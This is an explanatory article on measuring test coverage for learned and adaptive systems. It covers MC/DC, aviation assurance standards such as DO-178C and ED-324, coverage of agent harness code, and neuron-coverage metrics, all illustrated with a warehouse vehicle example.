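# Test coverage for adaptive and learning systems

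## What test coverage measures

Test coverage measures how much of a stated list of items a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary software, the list usually comes from the program's code or its written requirements. Engineers count the statements, branches or requirements, and report the percentage that the tests reached. They use the figure to find untested parts of a program and to help decide when to stop testing.

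Test coverage was first used for programs that people write line by line. Many systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Others adapt, changing their behaviour while running in response to their surroundings, their own state or new data. Coverage for these systems is still the share of a list that tests exercise, but what belongs on the list is much less obvious.

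A driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse might recognise obstacles with a camera network, a neural network trained on pictures. Its braking controller might estimate the floor's grip from the vehicle's recent stops and brake earlier when the estimate is low. The floors might be dry, wet, oily or, in the cold store, icy.

### Obligations, criteria and adequacy

A test obligation is one item that the tests must exercise, such as a branch in the code or a stop on an oily floor. A coverage criterion is the rule that yields the list of obligations. A textbook definition by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt requires this rule to describe its test requirements completely and unambiguously. "Stop once on each of the four floors from each of three speeds" meets the definition and yields twelve obligations, while "Test the vehicle thoroughly on slippery floors" is too vague to meet it.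 Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critique of one way of measuring coverage in deep neural networks (DNNs).

Coverage is then a fraction:

coverage = obligations that the tests meet ÷ obligations that some test could meet

If the tests include nine of the twelve stops, coverage is 75%. If a speed limiter in the cold store makes the fastest stop on ice impossible, that stop no longer counts toward the total, and coverage rises to nine elevenths, or 82%, without any new test. Such exclusions need to be justified, because no general method can find them all. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of two decades of research, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) note that even the simplest case is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether any input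 can make a given statement run.

Adequacy is the judgement that a test set is good enough for a stated purpose. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways of formalising it. One is a stopping rule, a function that takes a program, its specification and a test set and returns true or false. The other is a measurement, which takes the same inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1. A threshold such as 0.9 turns the measurement into a stopping rule. The formalism doesn't specify the threshold, so the people responsible for the system choose it, and they will usually want evidence besides coverage.

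### Four criteria on one short program

The vehicle's software might include a routine that sets a speed limit in metres per second:

```
limit = 2.0
if obstacle_near or floor_slippery:
    limit = 0.5
```

Only four combinations of inputs exist.

| Test | Obstacle near | Floor slippery | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 2 | no | no | 2.0 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.5 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0.5 |

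Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Test 1 alone runs them all, so it gives 100% coverage. If the programmer had left out the "if" line, so that the vehicle drove at 0.5 everywhere, test 1 would still pass.

Branch coverage requires the tests to exercise every transfer of control. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage. The "if" has two branches, one into the slow setting and one past it, and tests 1 and 2 cover both. But the floor is not slippery in either test, so both would still pass if the programmer forgot to check the floor and wrote only "if obstacle_near".

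Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and" or "or" inside it, and a decision is the whole expression that the conditions make up. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) gives the requirements from the aviation guidance DO-178C. Each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each one independently affects the outcome of its decision. The limit changes between tests 1 and 2, which differ only in the obstacle, and between tests 2 and 3, which differ only in the floor. The three tests therefore give 100% MC/DC, and the program that ignores the floor fails test 3.

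Test 4 does not increase MC/DC coverage, but it can catch a fault that tests 1 to 3 miss. If the programmer had written "exactly one of" instead of "or", tests 1 to 3 would all pass, but the vehicle would drive at full speed towards an obstacle on a slippery floor. Only multiple condition coverage, which requires every combination of condition values, guarantees that test 4 is included.

MC/DC doesn't require testing every combination of inputs because there can be too many to run. A decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reproduces a count of some 20,000 Boolean expressions in the software of five airborne systems. Most, 16,491 of them, had a single condition, but two had between 36 and 76. With 36 inputs and a hundred tests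 a second, running every combination would take nearly 22 years. NASA's software handbook recommends rewriting requirements to avoid such logic where possible, and using MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical.

DO-178B, the edition that the tutorial explains, sets stricter coverage criteria for software whose failure would be more dangerous. It requires statement coverage for software levels A to C, decision coverage (here the same as branch coverage) for levels A and B, and MC/DC for level A alone. MC/DC is still in use. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) lists DO-178 and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 among the standards that mandate it, and reports that several compilers added built-in support between 2019 and 2024.

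Statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC are all forms of structural coverage, in which the items to be covered come from the implementation. Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that at least one test exercises.

- Near an obstacle, the limit is 0.5.
- On a slippery floor, the limit is 0.5.
- If the camera fails, the vehicle stops.

Tests 1 to 3 achieve full MC/DC on the routine but exercise only two of the three requirements. If nobody wrote code for a camera failure, no list drawn from the code will reveal the omission. Conversely, tests 1 and 3, with a third test that disconnects the camera, exercise every requirement but never try a clear, dry aisle, because no requirement mentions the limit of 2.0. Measuring branch coverage would reveal that this case is untested.

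Hayhurst and colleagues describe how aviation practice combines requirements-based testing with code coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests executed. If some code was not executed, they look for a missing requirement or a missing requirements-based test. They do not write a test from the code itself, because a tester who does so tends to take whatever the code outputs as the expected result.

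Structural obligations also depend on how the programmer wrote the code. In an example from the same tutorial, a monitor for a red traffic light can read the red lamp directly or infer red from "not green and not yellow". Both versions meet the requirement, but the direct one has one condition to exercise and the inferred one has two.

### The ideal test set, and why practice uses substitutes

A program can pass a test set that meets any of these criteria and still be incorrect. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Ideally, in their view, a test set is adequate if passing it implies that the program is correct.

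The proof uses two properties that Zhu and colleagues restate. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one satisfying test set can reveal it. Suppose a criterion has both properties and one satisfying test set passes. Because the criterion is reliable, every other satisfying set passes too, so none of them reveals an error. Because it is valid, at least one of them would have revealed any error that existed. The program therefore has no errors.

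The vehicle example shows how hard it is for a criterion to be both reliable and valid. Suppose the brakes fail only on ice at high speed. Under the criterion "one stop on each floor", a slow stop on ice passes but a fast one fails, so the criterion is unreliable. The criterion "three stops on a dry floor" is perfectly reliable because every test set that satisfies it passes, but it is not valid because none of those sets can reveal the fault on ice. For any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid, so a criterion can have one of these properties and still be useless.

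When there are few enough inputs, testing all of them would satisfy both properties. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion satisfies both in general, and the field turned to approximations that people could apply, such as statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. Tools can calculate these measures, but a program can achieve full coverage and still be wrong. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that running every statement, or even every path, is usually not enough.

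### Properties of a usable criterion

A substitute for the ideal still has to behave like a measure of progress. Kim and colleagues hold that three properties are essential.

1. Adding tests never lowers coverage. In symbols, if test set *X* is part of test set *Y*, then *f*(*X*) ≤ *f*(*Y*).
2. The order of the tests makes no difference to the result.
3. Coverage has a known maximum, so that a team can set a target and tell when it has arrived.

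A criterion that ticks items off a finite list has all of these properties automatically. A new test never unticks an item, the order of the tests does not affect which items are ticked, and the maximum is the length of the list.

A coverage score that isn't based on a list of items to cover can fall when tests are added. Kim and colleagues criticize a neuron-based criterion that scores a test set by how widely the values inside a network vary. Suppose two tests produce the values +10 and −10 at one neuron, giving a variance of 100. If two more tests produce +5 and −5, the variance of all four values is only 62.5, although the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. The criterion's designers proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. With +5 and −5 first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. With +10 and −10 first,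 it reaches 100 and the other two tests are not counted. The score also has no maximum, so it can't show that testing is complete.

A list can also fail on the third property by being endless. Path coverage requires tests to follow every route through a program from start to finish, and a program with a loop may have infinitely many. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many routes can remain even after removing those that no input can trigger.

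The second property concerns the order in which a tester adds up separate tests. If the system has memory, the order of events within a test may still matter a great deal. For example, three stops on ice followed by one on a dry floor is a different test from the same stops in reverse. If the tester runs separate tests back to back without resetting the braking controller's grip estimate, each test starts with the estimate left by the previous one, so changing their order can change which obligations they meet. The tester must either reset the estimate or treat the whole run as one test.

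### Diversity, faults and the test oracle

A diverse test set, one whose tests differ greatly from one another, can still have low coverage. Forty stops on forty different oil spills are varied, but they cover only one of four floor types. Diversity also depends on how difference is measured. Kim and colleagues observe that two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different activity inside a network.

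Coverage and fault detection are separate measures. A single stop that sends the vehicle into a rack reveals a fault but meets only one of the twelve obligations. A test set that meets all twelve may reveal no faults, either because the vehicle has none or because the list omits the circumstances in which it fails. Experiments are needed to determine whether test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults.

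Coverage is also deliberately separate from the test oracle, which is how a tester decides whether observed behaviour is correct. A stop on ice counts as covered even if nobody measures the stopping distance. Mutation testing, which scores tests by the share of inserted faults they detect, originally also required the program under test to give correct outputs. Elaine Weyuker showed in 1986 that this requirement breaks the rule that adding tests cannot make an adequate test set inadequate, because a new test could expose a real failure. She suggested dropping the requirement.

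Which of two test sets is better can depend on the oracle. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives a small example of a program with memory. In each round, the program outputs the number it stored in the round before, then stores a new input, which is a whole number from −49 to 50. By mistake, it stores twice the input. One test plan tries all 100 inputs, each in a fresh one-round test. The other runs a single randomly chosen two-round test.

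Which test plan is more likely to find the fault depends on what the oracle checks. If the oracle checks only the output, the 100-test plan never finds the fault, because the bad number stays in storage until a second round. The two-round plan finds it with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first input is 0. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the 100-test plan always finds the fault, and the two-round plan finds it with probability 0.9999.

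The braking controller has the same structure. It stores a grip estimate after one stop and uses it at the next. If the controller is reset after every stop, a hundred stops could all look correct even though the stored estimate was wrong every time. To find the error, the tester needs either runs of several stops without a reset or a way to inspect the estimate.

### Four kinds of system

How much a past test reveals about future behaviour depends on what the system changes while it runs.

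A fixed learned model does not change during use. The vehicle's camera network is an example, provided that its maker stops training it before delivery. It always gives the same answer for the same picture, regardless of which pictures it processed earlier. It is difficult to test because the number of possible pictures is enormous.

The braking controller is a system with fixed adaptation rules, written by engineers, but its grip estimate changes with each stop. The vehicle may brake quite differently at the same speed on the same floor after ten dry stops than after ten icy ones. A test therefore also has to exercise the controller's history, meaning the sequence of earlier inputs and adaptations that affects how it responds now. The dangerous moment may be the first stop after the vehicle leaves a dry aisle for the cold store, when the estimate still describes the dry floor. A tester can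 set the estimate to any value and repeat that stop as often as necessary.

A system that keeps learning changes its learned component. Suppose the maker retrained the camera network every night on that day's pictures. Monday's test results would then apply to a network no longer in use on Tuesday. The new network might respond differently to any picture, including those the old one handled correctly. To repeat one of Monday's tests exactly, the tester would need a saved copy of Monday's network.

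A language-model agent with memory is a text-generating model that acts through software tools and keeps notes for its own later use. The warehouse might use one to plan the vehicles' routes. The model may be as fixed as the camera network, while its notes accumulate. If the agent notes that aisle 7 is oily, it can keep redirecting vehicles long after someone has cleaned the floor. A tester can step through the grip estimate's range because it is a single number, but can't list all the possible notes in the same way, because they can contain anything the agent is able to write.

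One product can combine several of these kinds, and the parts affect one another. If the camera network reports an obstacle late, the braking controller has to stop harder, which changes the grip estimate and therefore how the vehicle brakes at the next obstacle. Separate tests of the camera network and the braking controller would never exercise that sequence.

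## Why code coverage and requirements coverage say little about learned components

Testing a program's branches and requirements is worthwhile if they divide its behaviour into the cases that matter. Three premises make this a reasonable assumption for ordinary software.

1. Different kinds of behaviour run through different branches of the code, so tests that take every branch sample every kind.
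2. The written requirements list the cases that the system must handle.
3. Engineers can specify correct behaviour, and predict what the system will do, before it goes into operation.

The warehouse vehicle's speed-limit routine fits all three, unlike the camera network and the braking controller. The routine's programmer wrote an "if" statement because hazards call for a lower speed, the requirements mention both hazards, and anyone can work out the correct limit for each of the four combinations of inputs.

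### Branches do not separate kinds of behaviour

A neural network consists of units that each do a small calculation. A unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results together with one more stored number, the bias, and outputs the total. In a common design, it outputs zero if the total is negative. The code for a layer of ten such units can be very short:

```
for unit in range(10):
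    total = bias[unit]
    for i in range(number_of_inputs):
        total = total + weight[unit][i] * x[i]
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    output[unit] = total
```

Running the network on one photograph of an empty aisle executes every line and takes every branch, if at least one of the ten totals is negative and at least one is not. MC/DC requires no further tests, because the decision has only one condition. A tester could therefore reach 100% on all three structural criteria without showing the network a person.

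Training stores what a network learns in its weights and biases, not in its code. If all the weights and biases were replaced with random numbers, the network would no longer recognise anything, but processing a photograph would still execute the same few lines of code. If the training pictures showed people only in daylight and the network misses people in dim light, no line of code is wrong, and no branch separates dim pictures from bright ones.

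Which units are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output) varies from picture to picture. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the next layer's totals. Ten units have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off patterns, and each picture produces one of them. Fewer patterns may be possible if the layer has few inputs. With a single number as input, each unit could switch at only one point, and ten points divide a line into at most eleven stretches, so at most eleven patterns could occur. A photograph supplies thousands of numbers, enough for all 1,024 patterns to be possible.

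Path coverage would distinguish these patterns, because each is a different path through ten passes of the "if". But each extra unit doubles the number of possible patterns, so a layer of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than anyone could test.

### One picture can satisfy a requirement

If the requirements for the camera network include "detect pedestrians", a single photograph of someone standing in a well-lit aisle is enough to cover that requirement.

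The team can write more detailed requirements, such as detecting people who are crouching, half hidden by a pallet or standing in dim light. This helps, but one photograph is still enough to count each requirement as covered. The team also has to know which details to write down. Workers in the cold store wear hooded coats, and if nobody thinks to mention hoods, requirements coverage can reach 100% without any test that includes a hooded worker.

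Testing a numerical requirement, such as "detect at least 99% of pedestrians", takes many photographs, and the result depends on how many of each kind of case they include. Suppose a test set contains photographs of 1,000 people, 990 standing and ten crouching. A network that detects everyone standing and nobody crouching scores 99% and passes.

The requirements contain so little detail because the training data replaces much of the specification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) states that traditional standards such as DO-178 fall short for AI-based systems because development has shifted from requirements-driven to data-driven. The vehicle's makers collected pictures, labelled each one "person" or "no person", and used training to find weights that reproduce the labels, without ever writing a rule for what a person looks like.

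A set of labelled images does not list the cases it contains. Among 50,000 photographs, 300 might show someone crouching, but the label "person" does not distinguish those photographs from the rest. If no photograph shows someone crouching, nothing in the data indicates that the case is missing. Labelling mistakes also become part of the specification. If the labellers overlooked workers half hidden by pallets, a network that also overlooks them matches its data perfectly.

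The team could treat the training pictures as the list and run the network on every one. That would give 100% coverage of a very long list, but training has already adjusted the weights to fit those pictures, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the network will perform on new ones. Developers usually hold some pictures back for testing, but if these come from the same collection, they are likely to share its omissions.

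Aviation certification traditionally requires developers to trace each function to a documented requirement and to show by testing that the software meets it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that for machine learning, regulators must assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software.

### Engineers cannot always predict the correct output

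For a fixed network, the main difficulty is specifying correct behaviour. Running the camera network on a picture shows what it does, but nobody can write a rule that gives the right answer for every picture, so someone has to look at each test picture and decide what the right answer is.

An adaptive system's behaviour is also hard to predict. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, examines this problem in aviation in the most detail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study, and NASA and the aerospace company Honeywell carried it out to determine how far the existing software guidance, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, could work for aircraft systems that change their behaviour in response to feedback. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues write that safety assurance assumes that "correct behavior of a system can be specified, predicted,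 and verified" before operation.

In their account, every adaptive system has a built-in model of the desired performance and a learning part that adjusts the system's parameters in response to measurements, to bring actual performance close to the model. The warehouse vehicle's braking controller works this way if it compares how quickly the vehicle slowed with how quickly it should have slowed, and uses the difference to correct its grip estimate.

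Wilkinson and colleagues identify two difficulties. The parameters are usually real numbers, so they have infinitely many possible values even within a narrow range. Engineers cannot feasibly show, by review, testing or conventional analysis, that the system meets all its requirements at every one of those values. Even testing a sample can take too long. For a controller with ten learned parameters, testing every combination of just ten values of each would take ten billion tests, or about three years at a hundred tests a second, for a single input. The tester would also need a reason to believe that the system meets its requirements between the values tried.

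The other difficulty is the test oracle, because the correct output depends on what the system has learned so far. Wilkinson and colleagues describe this learned state as unobservable and therefore unknown.

This second difficulty depends on how much access the tester has. The example controller in the study was deterministic, so if it started with the same learned values, the same inputs always produced the same outputs. In a laboratory, a tester who can load those values can repeat a test exactly, as with the vehicle's grip estimate. The tester can also save and reload a large table of learned weights, but cannot tell from its numbers what the correct output should be.

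### DO-178C and an adaptive flight controller

Wilkinson and colleagues went through the objectives of DO-178C one by one for an example adaptive flight controller. For each, they recorded its purpose, why the controller made it harder to satisfy, and which techniques might help. Several of the results concern testing and coverage.

| DO-178C objective | Difficulty with the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
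| Break requirements down until they define all of the software's behaviour | The learned state depends on the controller's operating history |
| Test the finished program against its requirements | Testers would need cases for every combination of input and learned state |
| Write correct test procedures and expected results | Expected results depend on the input, the learned state and whether learning has settled |
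| Cover the requirements with tests | Testers struggle to write normal cases for all adaptive behaviour, and abnormal cases that expose unintended functions |
| Cover the code's statements, decisions and conditions | Structural coverage cannot measure how completely the tests explore inputs and learned states |
| Meet coding standards | Possibly no harder than usual |

They still call for conventional structural coverage, with complete statement and decision coverage, and suggest mathematical proofs that cover every path through the program. They add that even this would not be adequate for MC/DC and would leave the learned state unmeasured. They conclude that engineers need a new counterpart to structural coverage for the learned state.

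Wilkinson and colleagues also ask for a way to divide the learned state into equivalence classes, which are groups of values that a tester treats as interchangeable, so that one test can represent the whole group. For the grip estimate, a class might be every value between 0.4 and 0.5. This is justified if braking changes smoothly with the estimate, but not if the controller switches to a different braking mode at 0.47. They list partitioning based on continuity as a possible technique, but in 2016 they considered both the general method for forming classes and the new coverage measure unknown.

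DO-178C also has objectives for files of data that affect how software behaves, such as databases. Checking a file of network weights against these objectives can show that the vehicle has loaded the intended weights, but not that the weights are good. An engineer can check an entry in a runway database by measuring the runway, but no requirement gives the correct value of a single weight, and two networks with entirely different weights can perform equally well.

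Wilkinson and colleagues recommend relying less on testing and more on mathematical analysis and simulation. They think certification based mainly on testing is unlikely to succeed because "the test difficulty is insuperable unless guided by analysis." They would also restrict what the system may learn. Their suggestions include limits on the range of learned values, monitors that detect unstable behaviour, a fallback when a monitor raises an alarm, and a rule that stops learning when the measurements contain little useful information.

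For the vehicle, this approach makes part of the list finite again. Engineers could confine the grip estimate to a fixed range and have a monitor switch to the lowest value if the estimate leaves that range. Testers can then test the limit, the monitor and the switch as ordinary requirements. Engineers have to use analysis for the values inside the range. If they can prove that too low an estimate only makes the vehicle brake earlier, testers concerned with collisions can concentrate on estimates that are too high.

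The study is limited as evidence because its table records engineers' judgements about one example rather than test results, and they ran out of resources before finishing it. The study is not FAA policy. The argument about the learned state applies only partly to a fixed network, which has just one learned state.

### What aviation authorities and standards bodies ask for

In 2019, the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee to develop the missing guidance for aviation. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), described concerns about using existing standards for machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

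That standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to establish industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The committee has repeatedly postponed it. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of the year. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September, and August slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026.

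The committee missed that target as well. In October 2026, the responsible working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish three companion documents by the end of June 2027. One examines gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so the standard may need further work before it suits components trained that way.

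At a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) presented a proposed rule amendment on the trustworthiness of AI and a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper. The draft extends EASA's earlier technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

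EASA's approach adds "learning assurance" to conventional software assurance. The developer must provide evidence that the data and training process were sound and that the trained component performs well enough on new inputs. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, led by a group including Airbus Protect, to find concrete ways to meet these requirements. In its guidance, EASA also asks for coverage of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Much of what testers must cover is therefore in the data and the operating environment rather than the code.

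### Where code coverage still helps

A product with a learned component also contains ordinary software. In the vehicle, handwritten code reads the camera image, resizes it, passes it to the network and turns a reported obstacle into a braking command. If that code handles only one obstacle at a time, even a perfect network will not prevent a collision with a second. Branch coverage can show that no test included two obstacles.

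The harness of a language-model agent is the ordinary software around the model. It sends text to the model, interprets the reply, runs tools and manages memory. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test the harnesses of ten open-source agents, including the coding assistant Aider and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. Each agent was popular, with at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and had a test suite that the researchers could run.

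They paid particular attention to harness code that depends on the model's output, and built a tool to find it. The tool marks every call to a language model and follows the reply through the program, including variables, data structures and function calls. It counts code as dependent if the code uses a value derived from the reply, or runs only because of a decision based on such a value. It continues until it finds no more dependent code.

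Suppose the warehouse's route-planning agent replies "close aisle 7". The line that extracts the number 7 depends on the reply's data. The routine that redirects vehicles also depends on it, because it runs only when the reply contains a request to close an aisle. The code that connects to the model doesn't depend on the reply's data.

On average, dependent code made up 22.35% of the lines in the ten projects but 31.71% of the branches, so it contained a disproportionate share of the decisions. The developers' existing tests left much of it unexercised.

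| Average across ten agents | Code depending on model output | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 44.27% | 49.48% |
| Branch coverage | 41.18% | 36.84% |
| Mutation score | 33.60% | not reported |

Average branch coverage was higher for this code than across the projects as a whole, so developers were not neglecting it in particular. Line coverage of dependent code varied widely between projects, from 5.39% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 92.83% in the coding assistant Kimi Code.

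The mutation score shows that the tests detected only about a third of the faults that the researchers inserted. Xiong and colleagues report that no test reached 38.36% of the faults, and that tests ran another 25.92% without failing. More coverage might expose some of the faults that no test reached. To detect the ones that tests already run, developers need either inputs that make the fault affect the result or better checks on the result.

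The researchers sampled 700 branch conditions in dependent code to see which decisions the tests missed. The tests had exercised every outcome of 25.57% of the conditions, some outcomes of 24.57%, and none of 49.86%. They fully covered 38.18% of the conditions that handle requests to use a tool. Valid examples of these requests are easier to write because tools usually require a fixed format. The tests fully covered only 14.29% of the conditions that coordinate an agent's work, and reaching those often requires a realistic sequence of earlier replies and results.

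Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that imitate such sequences, and Xiong and colleagues built on the same idea. Their tool, HarnessTester, uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code and guides it to follow the formats and event order the harness requires. In two hours per project, it raised average line coverage of dependent code by 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41 points.

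The researchers then checked whether the new tests found real faults. They collected 250 past bugs that the projects' existing tests could not detect, and specified which functions or classes the tool should test. Even with these targets, HarnessTester's tests revealed only 43 of the bugs. A version without the guidance on formats and order revealed 15, and the best general-purpose tools in the comparison revealed two.

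The generated tests found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time the researchers submitted their paper. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving a record of its actions. It searched text, dictionaries and simple lists, but skipped any list inside another list. The generated test put a fake credential in an inner list, saved the record and found the credential still there. Branch-by-branch testing is well suited to such faults because the program mishandles that kind of list regardless of how the model came to produce it.

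The tests reveal much less about the model. The developers of all ten agents used scripted stand-ins for it extensively in their tests. Such tests can show that the harness closes aisle 7 when it receives the reply "close aisle 7", but even with 100% coverage of the dependent code, they cannot show whether the real model would send that reply after someone had cleaned the floor.

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure tests for code written by language models in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*. They divide the prompt, the written instruction to the model, into separate requirements. They then ask a language model whether a given test follows from the prompt, and ask again while directing the model's attention to one requirement. The requirement counts as covered if this makes the model sufficiently more confident that the test follows.

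In one example, the prompt specifies a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty version omits the special case. An ordinary test with *n* below *m* executes every statement and passes, but prompt coverage shows that the −1 requirement is untested. On two collections of programming tasks, tests guided by prompt coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. However, the faults were in the programs, and prompt coverage does not measure how thoroughly anyone has tested the model that wrote them.

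## Coverage of a neural network's internal activity

A single photograph can cause every line of a neural network's code to run while leaving most of its units at low values. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring tests by those values instead of by the code they run. For most of the networks they tried, one randomly picked input gave 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the units. Other researchers have since proposed many similar measures.

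Researchers usually call the units neurons. A neuron's activation on a given picture is the number it outputs:

activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The *x* values are the outputs of the previous layer, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is the bias. The activation function *f* varies between designs. The function described earlier replaces negative totals with zero.

Suppose one layer of the warehouse vehicle's camera network has four neurons, A to D. On the training pictures, each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1. A tester then runs three new pictures and records these activations:

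| Test picture | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Standing worker | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hooded worker | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold on some test ÷ all neurons

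With a threshold of 0, the picture of the empty aisle alone gives 100% coverage. With a threshold of 0.5, C never counts as covered, so all three pictures together give 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, only A and D count, so coverage is 50%.

The threshold matters just as much in real networks. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of several networks on their standard test sets. The networks included LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and ResNet20, a larger one that classifies colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Both have test sets of 10,000 images.

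| Threshold | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 61.90% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 30.95% | 99.16% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 13.99% |

The ResNet20 tests look far more thorough than the LeNet-1 tests at a threshold of 0.50, but less thorough at 0.75. The definition gives no basis for choosing between the two thresholds.

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a network that distinguishes cars from faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A clown's red nose would activate both, and the network might then classify the clown as a car. Random testing is unlikely to include a clown, but neuron coverage doesn't require one either. A picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face cover both neurons without either one activating both.

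### Dividing up each neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes more levels of neuron activity than active and inactive. It first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. It treats the range between them as the neuron's main region and everything outside it as a corner case. It uses this range because the full distribution of activations would take too much computation in a network of practical size.

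For *k*-multisection coverage, they divide each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and count how many the tests reach:

*k*-multisection coverage = sections reached, summed over all neurons ÷ (*k* × number of neurons)

With *k* = 2, the sections in the example run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. A and B reach both sections. C reaches only the lower one. D also reaches only the lower one, because its activation of 1.20 is outside the range. Coverage is therefore six of eight sections, or 75%.

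The same pictures reach 11 of 40 sections (27.5%) when *k* = 10, and 11 of 4,000 (less than 0.3%) when *k* = 1,000. Each picture can reach at most one section per neuron, so full coverage takes at least *k* pictures.

Usman and colleagues report that coverage of LeNet-1 drops from 95.0% to 60.23% when *k*, the number of sections, rises from 10 to 1,000. The choice of *k* can also change which of two test sets scores higher. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tested a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. They compared its normal test set of 17,500 texts with an equally large set made by repeatedly shuffling the words of 100 texts. With ten sections, the normal set added 7.68 percentage points to the coverage that the training data had already achieved, and the shuffled set added 3.69. With 100 sections, the normal set added 1.92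 points and the shuffled set added 2.99.

Neuron boundary coverage counts corner cases. Each neuron has two obligations, one activation above its training range and one below it. In the example, D's 1.20 meets one of the eight obligations, for 12.5%. Four of the obligations require an activation below 0, which these neurons never output, so no test can meet them. Excluding those four raises coverage to 25%. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper boundary, so it also gives 25%.

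Boundary coverage depends heavily on the most extreme training pictures. If one overexposed training picture had raised D to 3, D's range would run from 0 to 3. The hooded worker would no longer count as a corner case, and each of D's sections would be three times as wide.

Low boundary coverage gives a tester some information. LeNet-1's standard test set scored only 0.87%, which Usman and colleagues attribute to the test set's close resemblance to the training data.

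Top-*k* coverage counts a neuron as covered if its activation is among the *k* highest in its layer on at least one test. It doesn't need a training range. With *k* = 1, the three pictures cover B, A and D, which is 75% of the neurons. With *k* = 3, C is also covered, because it ranks third for the picture of the empty aisle. With *k* = 4, any single picture gives 100%.

### Effects of one neuron on another

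The measures so far treat each neuron's output separately. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to count effects between neighbouring layers. They treated a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision, with each such pair forming a test obligation.

Under their sign-sign criterion, two tests together cover a pair if three things happen between them:

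- The condition neuron switches on or off.
- No other neuron in its layer switches.
- The decision neuron switches on or off.

A neuron is on if its total, before the activation function, is zero or more. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. Here, P, Q and R are the neurons of one layer, and S is a neuron in the next.

| Test | P total | Q total | R total | S total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
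| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

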